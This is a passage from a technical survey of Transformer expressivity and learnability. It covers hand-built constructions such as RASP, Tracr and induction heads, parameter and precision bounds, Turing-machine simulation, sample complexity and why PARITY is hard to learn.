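Position 3 has the highest score, so the output is B. With $\beta = 10$, this position gets 99.3% of the attention weight, and with $\beta = 100$, Tracr's default, the other positions get a negligible share. If the current token is new, no stored token matches, so they all score 0 and the start marker has the highest score, 1/2. The head then copies the start marker, which stands for "no prediction". Lindner and colleagues note that trained models sometimes use their first token in a similar way.

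In the string A B A B A C A, the final A matches three earlier As, which are followed by B, B and C. The three matches have equal scores, so the head returns a mixture of two-thirds B and one-third C. Yang and colleagues describe two other versions. One favours later positions by adding a small term to the scores, and outputs C, the most recent continuation. The other counts how often each pair of tokens has occurred and outputs B, the most frequent continuation. The three versions agree whenever the current token has occurred exactly once before.

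### Programs that become weights

Writing matrices by hand soon becomes tedious, and it is easy to make mistakes. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a small programming language called RASP, whose operations correspond to parts of a Transformer. Each variable is a sequence with one value per position. Elementwise operations, such as adding two variables or comparing them, correspond to MLPs. The operation `select` checks a condition on every pair of positions, which produces an attention pattern, and `aggregate` averages a variable over the selected positions. MAJORITY takes two lines:

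```
frac = aggregate(select_all, indicator(tokens == 1))
maj  = frac > 1/2
```

Under a causal mask, and with one earlier match, so does induction:

```
prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
copy = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

The second line needs `prev`, so its head has to be in a later layer. Weiss and colleagues use such dependencies to work out how many layers and heads a program needs.

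RASP's `selector_width` operation also counts the selected positions. Attention only averages, so it has to count indirectly. The head attends equally to the $w$ selected positions and the start marker, with a value of 1 at the start marker and 0 elsewhere. It returns $1/(1+w)$, and an MLP converts this to $w$. If two positions are selected, the head returns 1/3 and the MLP returns 2. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that this requires weights that grow linearly with sequence length. The paper defines a more restricted language, RASP-L, which limits how programs can use such counts and position indices.

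C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is narrower still. Only one of its operations combines information from different positions, and it counts the positions so far that satisfy a condition $P$:

$$C(i) = \#\{\, j \le i : P(j) \,\}$$

C-RASP programs can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with Boolean logic. For MAJORITY, a program counts the 1s and the 0s and checks which is larger. On 1 0 1 1 0, the count of 1s runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and the count of 0s runs 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, so the answer is yes. A uniform head with a causal mask returns each count divided by $i$, and dividing both counts by the same number does not change which is larger. Because the condition $P(j)$ cannot refer to $i$, C-RASP has no direct counterpart to the first induction head, which has to select position $i-1$.

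Weiss and colleagues derived only the number of heads and layers from a RASP program. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into actual weights. Tracr first traces how the program's variables depend on one another and lists the values each variable can take. These lists are finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. Next, it translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It then assigns these parts to layers, gives every variable its own coordinates and fills in the matrices. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model uses 14 coordinates, 12 of them for the input. One MLP marks each x with a 1, and one head, which is the MAJORITY head with a mask, averages the marks. On the input x a c x, the model returns 1, 1/2, 1/3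 and 1/2.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. Shaw and colleagues added them in ALTA by giving every layer the same weights, so that the network repeats one step until it finishes. Their PARITY program stores a running parity and a "done" flag at each position. At the start, the parity is the bit itself and only the first position is done. In each layer, if a position is not done but its left neighbour is, the position combines the two parities with exclusive-or and sets its own flag. For 1 0 1, the parities are 1, 0, 1 at the start, 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The final 0 at the last position means that the number of 1s is even. A string of $n$ bits takes $n-1$ passes through the layer.

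The *Cookbook* collects constructions like these as recipes, with lemmas for running them in sequence or in parallel. It also records which recipes are exact. For example, an MLP with ReLUs can add two numbers or take their maximum exactly, but it can only approximate a comparison, because a continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1. Constructions in other papers recognise balanced brackets or carry out gradient descent on a regression problem.

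### Small lookup tables inside an algorithm

The two constructions above don't use the MLPs, but most programs need them. Constructions for those programs often rely on universal approximation. RASP allows any elementwise operation, and Weiss and colleagues justify this by citing the theorem that a large enough MLP can approximate almost any function. Tracr builds such MLPs explicitly. For a variable with a few discrete values, the MLP is a lookup table. For a numerical variable, the first layer sorts the input into buckets and the second assigns an output to each bucket. If a head can select at most five positions, converting $1/(1+w)$ to $w$ takes a table with six entries.

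Yang and colleagues give an exact version for Boolean functions. To compute any function of $m$ bits, the MLP has one hidden unit for each of the $2^m$ possible inputs $\xi$:

$$h_\xi = \text{ReLU}\left((2\xi - \mathbf{1}) \cdot x - |\xi| + 1\right)$$

where $|\xi|$ is the number of 1s in $\xi$. This unit is 1 if $x = \xi$ and 0 for every other string of bits. With two bits and $x = 10$, the units for 00, 01, 10 and 11 have the values 0, −1, 1 and 0 before the ReLU, so only the unit for 10 is active. The output weights are simply the truth table, which for exclusive-or is 0, 1, 1, 0.

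This is the same lookup as in the proof by Yun and colleagues, and its size also grows exponentially with the number of input variables. But its input is a few variables that the algorithm has already computed, rather than the whole string. For MAJORITY on ten-bit strings, a table that takes the number of 1s as input needs 11 entries instead of 1,024. For 40 bits, it needs 41 instead of about a trillion. Averaging has already discarded the order of the bits, which does not affect the answer.

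Tables can still become too large when an operation depends on several variables. Suppose an MLP has to check whether five letters form a word on a list. A table of all combinations has $26^5$ entries, or about 12 million. ALTA uses a separate rule for each case that matters, so a list of 1,000 words needs about 1,000 rules.

Merrill and colleagues also prove that one layer with one uniform head can recognise any set of bit strings if the next step can use an unrestricted lookup table. The embedding represents a 1 at position $i$ as $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the $i$th prime number, and a 0 as 0. For 1 0 1 1 0, the sum is $1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 59/70$. Since $70 = 2 \times 5 \times 7$, the 1s must be at positions 1, 3 and 4. One fraction encodes the whole string, so the table can give the answer for any string, even for problems that no computer can solve. Merrill and colleagues call this construction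 unrealistic and rule it out by requiring floating-point numbers, which limit each vector to about $\log n$ bits.

The prime-number network and the four-weight MAJORITY network both use uniform attention, so if we found uniform attention in a trained model, we would still need to know what its head averages and what the MLP does with the result. A construction also explains less when it leaves more of the task to a lookup table.

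### Constructions as hypotheses about trained models

Suppose a trained two-layer Transformer reads A B C A and predicts B. The induction construction gives us a specific variable to look for, the identity of the previous token. If the network uses this mechanism, we should be able to read "A" from the vector at B's position after the first layer.

We can also predict what happens if we change that variable. If we swap the previous tokens stored at B and C without changing the input, C's position now stores "A", so the prediction should change from B to C. Removing the first head should prevent the second from finding a match, even though the second head is unchanged.

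Finally, the construction predicts behaviour on new inputs. The second head only checks whether two tokens are the same, so the network should copy random sequences that never occurred in training. The string A B A B A C A would distinguish the three versions of the mechanism.

These predictions are the main reason researchers propose using constructions to understand trained models. Yang and colleagues describe their recipes as a library of idealised circuits for analysing existing networks. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing part of a trained model with compiled weights to test whether the program describes that part correctly. They also recommend testing interpretability tools on compiled models, because the algorithm each model runs is known in advance.

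In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) study a more complex ability. A language model that sees "the program was translated by a compiler" turned into "translated (a compiler, the program)" can often do the same to a new passive sentence. Smolensky and colleagues wrote a program that fills in such templates and compiled it into a slightly modified Transformer. They say it is hard to find out how trained models do this partly because few hypotheses are precise enough to test, and that their program can supply some.

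Both they and Weiss and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Taken literally, this means that understanding a mechanism requires being able to build it. It doesn't imply that building one mechanism is enough to understand another that produces the same behaviour.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the mechanism that does produce it. A spring or a battery could turn the hands of a sealed clock, and we have to open the clock to find out which one does. Carl Craver, writing about neuroscience, places how-plausibly explanations in between. These fit what we know about the parts, but we have not yet confirmed them.

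A construction on its own is a how-possibly explanation. Smolensky and colleagues explicitly address only how a network could learn from examples in its prompt, not how trained language models actually do so. To establish that a trained model uses the construction's algorithm, we would have to find the construction's variables in the model, show by intervention that its output depends on them as predicted, and rule out other mechanisms that pass the same tests.

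High accuracy doesn't show that a trained model follows a particular algorithm. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) distinguishes a learned algorithm's effectiveness, or how often it gives the right output, from its faithfulness, or how closely its internal steps match those of a known algorithm. The paper's experiments use graph neural networks, but the distinction applies equally to Transformers. For example, when Merrill and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers on MAJORITY, the networks also did well on longer strings, which is evidence only of effectiveness.

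Weiss and colleagues compared attention patterns as well as outputs. They wrote RASP programs for eight tasks and trained Transformers with the number of layers and heads each program needs. The best network for each task reached at least 95.9% accuracy, and most exceeded 99.5%. But they report a full match between the learned attention and the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in a string with a start marker. When the task was reversing a string, the second layer matched the program, but the first seemed to compute the string's length differently.

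Sorting is the clearest case where the RASP program is a wrong hypothesis about the trained network. The program sorts correctly but needs two layers, so the one-layer networks that reached 99.0% accuracy cannot be running it. Their attention was close to uniform, and Weiss and colleagues think they count how often each token occurs and work out the sorted string from the counts, which is possible because the alphabet is small. By contrast, accuracy on reversing fell from 99.9% to 23.1% without the second layer, as we would expect if the network needed both of the program's steps.

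A further experiment by Weiss and colleagues shows that a network can do a task accurately without using the hand-written program's method. They trained networks to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. The best network trained on the answers alone scored 99.6%, but its attention did not match the program's. Another network, trained with an extra penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, scored 99.9% and had attention similar to the program's. So training can reach something like the hand-written solution when it is guided by the program's attention patterns.

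Even an imperfect construction can be a good hypothesis about a trained model. According to Saldyt and Kambhampati, Shaw and colleagues also wrote a second PARITY program, which adds up the bits and then looks up whether the sum is odd. The Transformers they trained behaved more like this program than like the one that passes the parity along the string, although only the latter works at every length. The adding program needs a separate rule for each sum, so if no training string has more than 20 ones, nothing in the data determines the rule for 21. Shaw and colleagues prove more generally that if a program has parts that its training set never requires, the compiled network has weights that can change freely without affecting any prediction on the training set. This holds even if training also supervises every intermediate step.

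Even if a trained model runs the same algorithm as a construction, its weights will probably look very different. Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates throughout the network, whereas trained models probably use the same coordinates for several variables. Tracr also cannot express computations that make a token slightly more or less likely, which is much of what language models do. In a network without layer normalisation, we can rotate the coordinates of every vector and adjust the weight matrices to match. This changes nearly all the weights but none of the outputs, so differences between individual weights don't show that two networks run different algorithms.

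Lindner and colleagues found a difference of this kind after a little training. They took a compiled sorting model and trained a single matrix that compresses its vectors into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed. They also penalised the model for departing from the original layer outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. They traced the difference to the variable for each token's target position. The compiled model stores this variable as a 1 in one of several slots, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. A researcher looking for the original encoding would have missed the variable, even though the model still appears to compute each token's target position and move the token there.

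## The cost of each proof in parameters, precision and data

The network in the lookup proof by Yun and colleagues has about $10^{35}$ parameters for ten tokens, while the MAJORITY head has four nonzero weights. Better proof techniques could close only part of this gap, because there are far more functions than small networks, so a network that can compute every function has to be very large.

### Counting functions

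Suppose an architecture has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each. Its weights form a string of $Pb$ bits, so it can compute at most $2^{Pb}$ different functions. A Boolean function on $n$ bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of $2^n$ inputs, which gives $2^{2^n}$ functions. An architecture that can compute all of them must therefore satisfy

$$2^{Pb} \ge 2^{2^n}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad Pb \ge 2^n$$

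A Transformer architecture needs at least 2^n bits of parameters to be able to represent every Boolean function of n input bits, because each of the 2^(2^n) functions requires a different setting of the weights. For 20-bit inputs, the minimum is 1,048,576 bits, or 65,536 parameters of 16 bits each. For 40-bit inputs, it is about 69 billion such parameters. The bound holds for any arrangement of layers and heads.

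Even a small shortfall from the bound rules out most functions. If $Pb$ is ten less than $2^n$, the architecture misses at least 1,023 of every 1,024. So nearly every function needs about as many bits of weights as its full table contains. A construction can use far fewer bits only if the function has structure, meaning that a short string of bits (the weights) is enough to specify the whole table. The argument doesn't show which functions have this structure.

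*Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2023) discusses a proof by Park and colleagues that a network can memorise $N$ arbitrary yes-or-no labels with a number of parameters that grows more slowly than $N$. This is impossible if each parameter has a fixed number of bits, because there are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ inputs and the network would have too few distinct settings to represent them all. The proof works because it uses real-valued parameters, which can have unlimited digits, and stores the labels in those digits.

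### MAJORITY on twenty bits

MAJORITY has a lot of structure, and the cost depends on how much of it a method uses.

| Method | What it stores | Amount for 20 bits | Growth with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General table | An answer for each string | 1,048,576 | $2^n$ |
| Table that uses symmetry | An answer for each number of 1s | 21 | $n+1$ |
| Averaging head | Nonzero weights | 4 | None |

A 21-entry table is enough for PARITY too. But the averaging head relies on the answer changing only once, from no to yes, as the number of 1s increases. For PARITY the answer changes with every additional 1, so a single threshold is not enough.

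The head's weights stay the same at every input length, but its numerical margin shrinks like $1/n$. With 11 ones out of 20, the readout is 0.05. Telling a majority this narrow from a tie takes about $\log_2 n$ bits of precision, which is 5 bits for a string of length 20 and 20 bits for a string of length one million.

Number formats used in practice reach this limit quickly. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of 1/256. If a string has 257 bits and 129 of them are 1, the average is about 0.5019. This rounds to 0.5, so the head's output indicates a tie.

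We could instead give each 1 the value +1 and each 0 the value −1. The average is then 1/257, which bfloat16 represents well because its steps are much finer near zero. But the sum can be wrong if the head adds up its values one at a time. bfloat16 cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. For a string of 257 ones followed by 256 zeros, the running sum rises to 256, stays there for one step and then falls to 0, which is again a tie.

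### What precision and width buy

Whether a "fixed-precision" Transformer can solve MAJORITY therefore depends on where the rounding happens. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses a strict definition, with rounding after every operation, including those inside softmax. The order of a sum can then change its result. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 + 1 is 256, but 1 + 1 + 256 is 258. Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and David Chiang use a looser definition, in which attention computes its average exactly and rounds only afterwards. They prove that these Transformers recognise the same languages as programs in C-RASP, the language of prefix counts, and so can solve MAJORITY at every length.

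Limits on what Transformers can compute at a given precision come from comparing them with circuits that have a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length $n$. In the class AC⁰ the gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and in TC⁰ they can also compute MAJORITY, which no AC⁰ circuit family can compute. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's summary, softmax Transformers with a constant number of bits of precision recognise only languages in AC⁰, so no single one of them can compute MAJORITY for inputs of every length. Those with about $\log n$ bits recognise only languages in TC⁰. Hard attention that selects a single position stays within AC⁰ even at arbitrary precision, because it cannot average.

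The advantage of softmax over hard attention partly depends on precision. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) combines earlier results to show that hard attention can simulate any causal softmax Transformer with fixed precision and width.

Extra width does not make up for low precision in padded Transformers, which receive blank tokens as extra working space. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) defines a Transformer's volume, the number of bits available at each position, as its width times its precision. Distinguishing a million positions takes 20 bits, which can be stored in one 20-bit coordinate or 20 one-bit coordinates. If the volume is at least logarithmic in the input length, padded Transformers recognise exactly AC⁰ at constant precision and exactly TC⁰ when precision grows. One-bit coordinates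 are therefore enough to number the positions but not to compute MAJORITY. These results hold for softmax attention and for hard attention that averages ties, and growing width or precision faster than logarithmically does not let the Transformers recognise anything more.

Width that grows with the input can also make a construction uninformative. Altabaa and colleagues cite an observation by Sanford and colleagues that a wide enough Transformer can collect the whole input at one position and have the MLP do the remaining computation. If each length has its own network, the designer can also build answers into the networks themselves. For example, the network for length $N$ could output whether the $N$th computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can determine in general. To exclude this, Svete and colleagues require that a simple program with very little memory can build the network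 for each length.

Low precision can make Transformers easier to analyze. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) studies how long training strings must be to guarantee correct behaviour at every length. If precision grows logarithmically, no algorithm can compute such a bound in the worst case, so the paper uses the less expressive fixed-precision model.

### Running a Turing machine in low precision

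A Turing machine is a standard model of a general computer. It has a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. A Transformer can simulate one if it generates intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought. For each step of the machine, one token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal simulated a Turing machine in 2024 with a fixed set of weights, hard attention and precision that grows with the length of the computation. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues used softmax with constant precision, but their position vectors depend on the problem and make the parameter count grow faster than the running time. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) keeps both softmax and a fixed set of weights but needs exponentially many tokens. *The Expressive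 Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares these requirements, omitting constant factors, for a machine that runs for $t$ steps.

| Construction | Attention | Depth | Width | Bits | Parameters | Steps generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Constant | Constant | $\log t$ | Constant | $t$ |
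| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Constant | $\log t$ | Constant | $t(\log t)^2$ | $t \log t$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Constant | Constant | $t$ | Constant | Exponential in $t$ |
| Wei and colleagues | Hard | $\log t$ | $\log t$ | $\log\log t$ | $(\log t)^3$ | $t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | $\log t$ | $\log t$ | $\log\log t$ | $(\log t)^3$ | $t$ |

For a million steps, $(\log_2 t)^3$ is 8,000 and $t(\log_2 t)^2$ is 400 million.

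The hard part of the simulation is finding the symbol under the machine's head. This is whatever the machine last wrote there, so the network has to find the most recent token with the same head position. Brösamle and Eckstein write positions in binary, and the network finds this token by binary search, one bit per layer, so the depth grows like $\log t$. An MLP then looks up the machine's next step.

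Binary positions also allow softmax to replace hard attention with only a modest increase in the weights. Every activation is −1, 0 or 1, so every query–key product is a whole number, and the best score exceeds the next by at least $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$. If the gap is $g$, the softmax weights on $n$ tokens differ from the hard ones by at most $2n\exp(-g)$ in total. An extra MLP corrects errors of up to 1/4 by rounding each activation back to −1, 0 or 1, so a gap of 16 is enough for a million tokens. If $d_{\text{key}} = 25$, the original gap is 0.2, and multiplying $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by 9 each widens it to 16. In a construction where the gap shrinks like $1/n$, the factor would have to be about 4,000.

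Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for their construction up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas rounding can break the earlier logarithmic-precision constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits. The result is consistent with the circuit limits, which apply to Transformers with a constant number of layers and few or no intermediate tokens.

They also tested whether their cost estimates apply to trained models. They trained small Transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out each step of a search. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on long solutions, including many well within that limit. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while using 32-bit activations made almost no difference. We would expect this if long computations require more depth but not more precision. But extra layers help with many tasks, so the experiment is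 not evidence that the models use binary search.

### Retrieval by counting

Two models of computation can recognise the same languages and still differ greatly in the resources they need. Altabaa and colleagues use a retrieval task to prove this for C-RASP and softmax attention. The input lists all $2^m$ keys of $m$ bits, each with a value of +1 or −1, and ends with one key as a query. The network has to output that key's value.

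One softmax head of width $m+2$ can look up the value stored under an $m$-bit key. With bits written as ±1, the dot product of the query and a key is $m$ minus twice the number of bits in which they differ, so the matching key scores highest. Altabaa and colleagues multiply the scores by $\tfrac12\log(3m)$. For $m = 6$, the matching key then gets 42% of the attention, the query itself gets another 42% but has value 0, and the other 63 keys share 16%, so the output has the right sign even if all 63 have the opposite value. About $\log m$ bits of precision are enough.

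A C-RASP program has to do its counting before it sees the query. Suppose it uses $s$ counts. After $L = 2^m$ items, each count is a number from 0 to $L$, so together they can take at most $(L+1)^s$ values. There are $2^L$ ways to assign values to the keys. If two assignments lead to the same counts, the program gives the same answer for both, and it must be wrong for some key on which they differ. So

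$$(L+1)^s \ge 2^L, \qquad s \ge \frac{2^m}{\log_2(2^m+1)}$$

This is the same counting argument, applied to what the program stores about its input instead of to its weights. For $m = 20$, the program needs at least 52,000 counts, while the softmax head needs width 22. Similarly, a Transformer with only uniform attention, $D$ layers and $p$-bit activations needs width at least $2^m/(D(p+m))$, up to a constant.

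The equivalence that Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved is consistent with this because it does not take size into account. Their translation into C-RASP uses separate counts for every possible query vector, and there are $2^{pd}$ possible vectors with $d$ coordinates of $p$ bits each.

Altabaa and colleagues then trained both kinds of network for $m$ from 2 to 6. Softmax attention reached 100% accuracy in every run, while uniform attention fell to about 55% at $m = 6$, where guessing gives 50%. The theorem predicts that uniform attention does worse, but it doesn't explain the gap at this size. The larger uniform network had four layers and width 256. For $m = 6$ and 16-bit activations, the lower bound is less than 1, and a C-RASP program with one count per key needs only 64 counts. So weights that solve the task probably exist, but training did not find them. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge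 that difficulty of learning may have contributed.

### Approximation from a finite sample

Wei and colleagues propose a stricter kind of approximation theorem, called statistically meaningful approximation, in which the weights must come from data. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a family of networks and $\mathcal{G}$ a class of target functions. An ordinary approximation theorem requires only that each target in $\mathcal{G}$ have some network in $\mathcal{F}$ close to it. In the stricter version, we draw $N$ random inputs, label them with the target $G$, and choose the network $\hat F$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest average training loss on these examples. For every target in $\mathcal{G}$, the expected error of $\hat F$ on new inputs must be at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least 0.99 over the choice of sample. The same training loss must work for every target, but it may differ from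 the loss that measures the final error and may penalise some weights more than others.

Lookup tables show why this excludes some proofs. Suppose $\mathcal{G}$ contains every Boolean function on 20 bits, and we have 100,000 random examples. They fill less than a tenth of the table. The examples don't determine the other entries, so for a typical target any method gets about half of those wrong, and its overall error is at least 45%. Some network in the family matches the target perfectly, but the sample isn't enough to identify it. A symmetric function depends only on the number of ones in the input, so its table has just 21 entries and needs far fewer examples. A thousand random strings will leave a few entries empty, but only for counts that random strings almost never have.

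Constructions that depend on very fine numerical values also cause trouble. To bound the sample size, Wei and colleagues use the all-layer margin, the smallest change to the weights that makes the network's answer wrong. For a 20-bit string with 11 ones, changing the MAJORITY readout's threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 is enough, so the margin is at most 0.05. If a construction has margin at least $\gamma$ on nearly all inputs, and the absolute values of its $P$ weights add up to at most $\alpha$, the number of examples required is roughly

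$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{\alpha^2 \log P}{\gamma^2} + 1\right)$$

The number of parameters appears only inside a logarithm, so a large network is not a problem in itself. A small margin is.

Deep constructions tend to have small margins because errors build up. For example, if 100 layers each multiply by 1 and a final check requires the result to be above 0.5, lowering every weight to 0.993 makes the check fail. Wei and colleagues round after each layer, mapping anything above 2/3 to 1, so the answer stays the same unless some weight changes by more than 1/3.

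Wei and colleagues use this technique to prove that feed-forward networks can approximate Boolean circuits in the new sense, with a sample size polynomial in the size of the circuit. For Turing machines with $k$ states, an alphabet of $a$ symbols and at most $T$ steps, the Transformer has width about $ka + \log T$ and depth about $\log T$. The number of examples is polynomial in $k$, $a$ and $\log T$, and proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. Existing bounds on this number for earlier constructions grow at least linearly with $T$. Those constructions store positions as numbers as small as one over a power of $T$, so tiny changes to the weights can alter the answer. Wei and colleagues write positions in binary instead.

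Squaring the time limit, from a thousand steps to a million, only doubles $\log T$. This result is surprising because each example gives only the machine's final yes or no. But the theorem assumes we can find the network with the lowest training loss. This amounts to searching for a program that fits the examples, and Wei and colleagues say their training loss is computationally intractable to minimise. They leave optimisation out of the definition because it is unresolved even for simple two-layer networks.

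### Functions of a few tokens

*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) proves a sample bound for ordinary softmax attention. The bound covers sparse functions, which depend on only $s$ of the $T$ input tokens. An example is the AND of three particular bits out of 400, where the learner isn't told which bits matter.

Their main theorem limits the size of the weights (technically, several matrix norms) and counts how many meaningfully different functions the network can then compute. It follows that, with high probability over $N$ training examples, every network within the limits satisfies

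$$|\text{error on new data} - \text{error on training data}| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C \log(NT)}{N}}$$

up to further logarithmic factors. Here $C$ depends on the weight limits, the width and the depth, but not on $T$. Increasing the input from 400 tokens to 160,000 doubles $\log T$, so about twice as many examples are enough. The bound assumes that position vectors are fixed. If the network learns them freely, the dependence on $T$ could become linear.

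Edelman and colleagues also construct networks that stay within such limits. Attention selects the $s$ relevant positions, and an MLP computes the answer. The weights grow polynomially with $s$ if the answer depends only on how many of the selected bits are 1, as in AND or parity. For an arbitrary function of $s$ bits, they grow like $2^s$ because the MLP again has to store a table.

The theorem guarantees that a network with small weights that fits enough training data will also do well on new data from the same source. It doesn't cover whether gradient descent will reach such a network. In experiments with the AND of three bits out of 400, training overfitted with 100 examples and found the right function with 200. There are about 10.6 million ways to choose three bits, so identifying the right three takes at least 24 yes-or-no labels.

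Replacing AND with parity barely changes the sample bound but makes the relevant bits much harder to find. In the AND task, each relevant bit is informative on its own, because the label is never 1 when the bit is 0 and is 1 a quarter of the time when the bit is 1. In the parity task, the label is independent of any one or two of the three bits, so a learner that has found two of them still does no better than chance. Methods that use only averages over the data, such as gradient descent on large batches, need a number of steps that grows at least like $T^s$. With three bits out of 400, that is on the order of 64 million steps, even though a few hundred examples might contain enough information to identify the bits.

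Edelman and colleagues found that Transformers can learn the parity of three hidden bits out of 10, 15 or 20. Accuracy stayed at chance for a while and then jumped to 100%. They could not explain why gradient descent succeeds, though the search space is small, with only 1,140 possible triples for 20 bits.

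## Theories of which solutions training finds

Transformers can represent PARITY but usually fail to learn it, so it has become the main test case for theories of learnability. Three results about it seem to conflict. Universal approximation implies that, for each string length, some Transformer solves PARITY. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved limits on how well any single Transformer can do on PARITY as strings get longer. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) then gave explicit weights for a Transformer that solves PARITY at every length.

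### Three results about PARITY

A small feed-forward network can compute parity for strings of a fixed length $n$. Chiang and Cholak describe one from 1986 by Rumelhart and colleagues. It counts the 1s and checks whether the count $k$ is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to $n$. It then adds the results of the odd-numbered checks and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. For $k = 3$ this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and for $k = 4$ it gives 0. Longer strings need more hidden units, so each length has its own network.

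Hahn's limit applies to one network used at every length. Attention averages, so a single symbol among $n$ has little influence. If the other steps can magnify differences only by a fixed factor, changing one symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by $n$. But flipping any bit changes the parity, so the outputs before and after the flip must lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Both must therefore be very close to it. The network can still be right every time, but its confidence falls towards that of a coin toss. (Hahn also proved that hard attention to a single position cannot recognise PARITY at every length, however little confidence we ask for.)

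The network that Chiang and Cholak built has two layers and nine coordinates, and it behaves as Hahn's result requires. A start marker occupies position 0, and $n$ includes it. In the first layer, a uniform head computes $k/n$ and $1/n$. Each position's vector also contains $i/n$, so an MLP can mark the position whose index equals the count:

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(k-i-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(k-i) + \text{ReLU}(k-i+1)}{n}$$

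This is $1/n$ at $i = k$ and 0 elsewhere. The second layer then only has to compute whether the marked position is odd or even. One head attends more to odd positions, another attends more to even ones, and the output is the difference between their averages of the mark. For the string 1 0 1, with $k = 2$ and the heads' scores set to ±1, the weights are as follows.

| Position | Token | Mark | Weight, odd head | Weight, even head |
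|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The output is (0.06 − 0.44)/4, or about −0.095, which the final sigmoid turns into a 47.6% probability that the count is odd. The answer is correct, but the output shrinks like $1/n^2$. For 101 bits, its magnitude is about 0.00015, so the probability is either 50.004% or 49.996%.

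The three results are compatible because the approximation theorem allows a new network for each length, Hahn's bound limits confidence, and the construction gets every answer right with almost no confidence. Chiang and Cholak also make the answers confident by using layer normalisation without its stabilising constant, much as Merrill and colleagues did for MAJORITY. That step can magnify differences without limit, so Hahn's assumption no longer holds. The construction still depends on length through the position coordinate $i/n$. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer construction.

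Chiang and Cholak could not train a Transformer to compute PARITY. Hahn's bound does not explain this failure, because it applies equally to FIRST, the task of reporting the first bit of a string, which Transformers learn well. Trained models sometimes failed on FIRST when strings got longer, because a fixed gap in attention scores gives the first position less weight as the length $n$ grows. Multiplying the scores by $\log n$ helped. With a gap of $c$, the first position's weight is then $n^c/(n^c + n - 1)$, which goes to 1 for any $c$ above 1. No such simple change makes PARITY learnable, so we need a property that distinguishes the two tasks.

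### Average sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, propose average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, this is the number of bits in a string whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all $2^n$ strings. It is 1 for FIRST and $n$ for PARITY, where every flip changes the answer.

For MAJORITY with an odd number of bits, a flip matters only if the vote was decided by one. With three bits, six of the eight strings are that close, and each has two bits that could change the result, so the average is 12/8, or 1.5. In general it is

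$$as_n(\text{MAJORITY}) = \frac{n}{2^{\,n-1}}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

MAJORITY's average sensitivity is about 8 for 101 bits and 80 for 10,001 bits, while PARITY's is 101 and 10,001. On some strings MAJORITY is about half as sensitive as PARITY, but such strings become rare as the strings get longer.

Because attention dilutes each bit, a network that computes a sensitive function has to amplify small differences somewhere. It can use large weights or layer normalisation, and Hahn and Rofin prove a trade-off between the two:

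$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

Here $C$ grows with the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of heads, and Blowup measures how much the layer normalisations magnify their inputs in total. The right-hand side for PARITY is about 5 for 100-bit inputs and 33 for 10,000-bit inputs, while for MAJORITY it shrinks slowly as the input gets longer.

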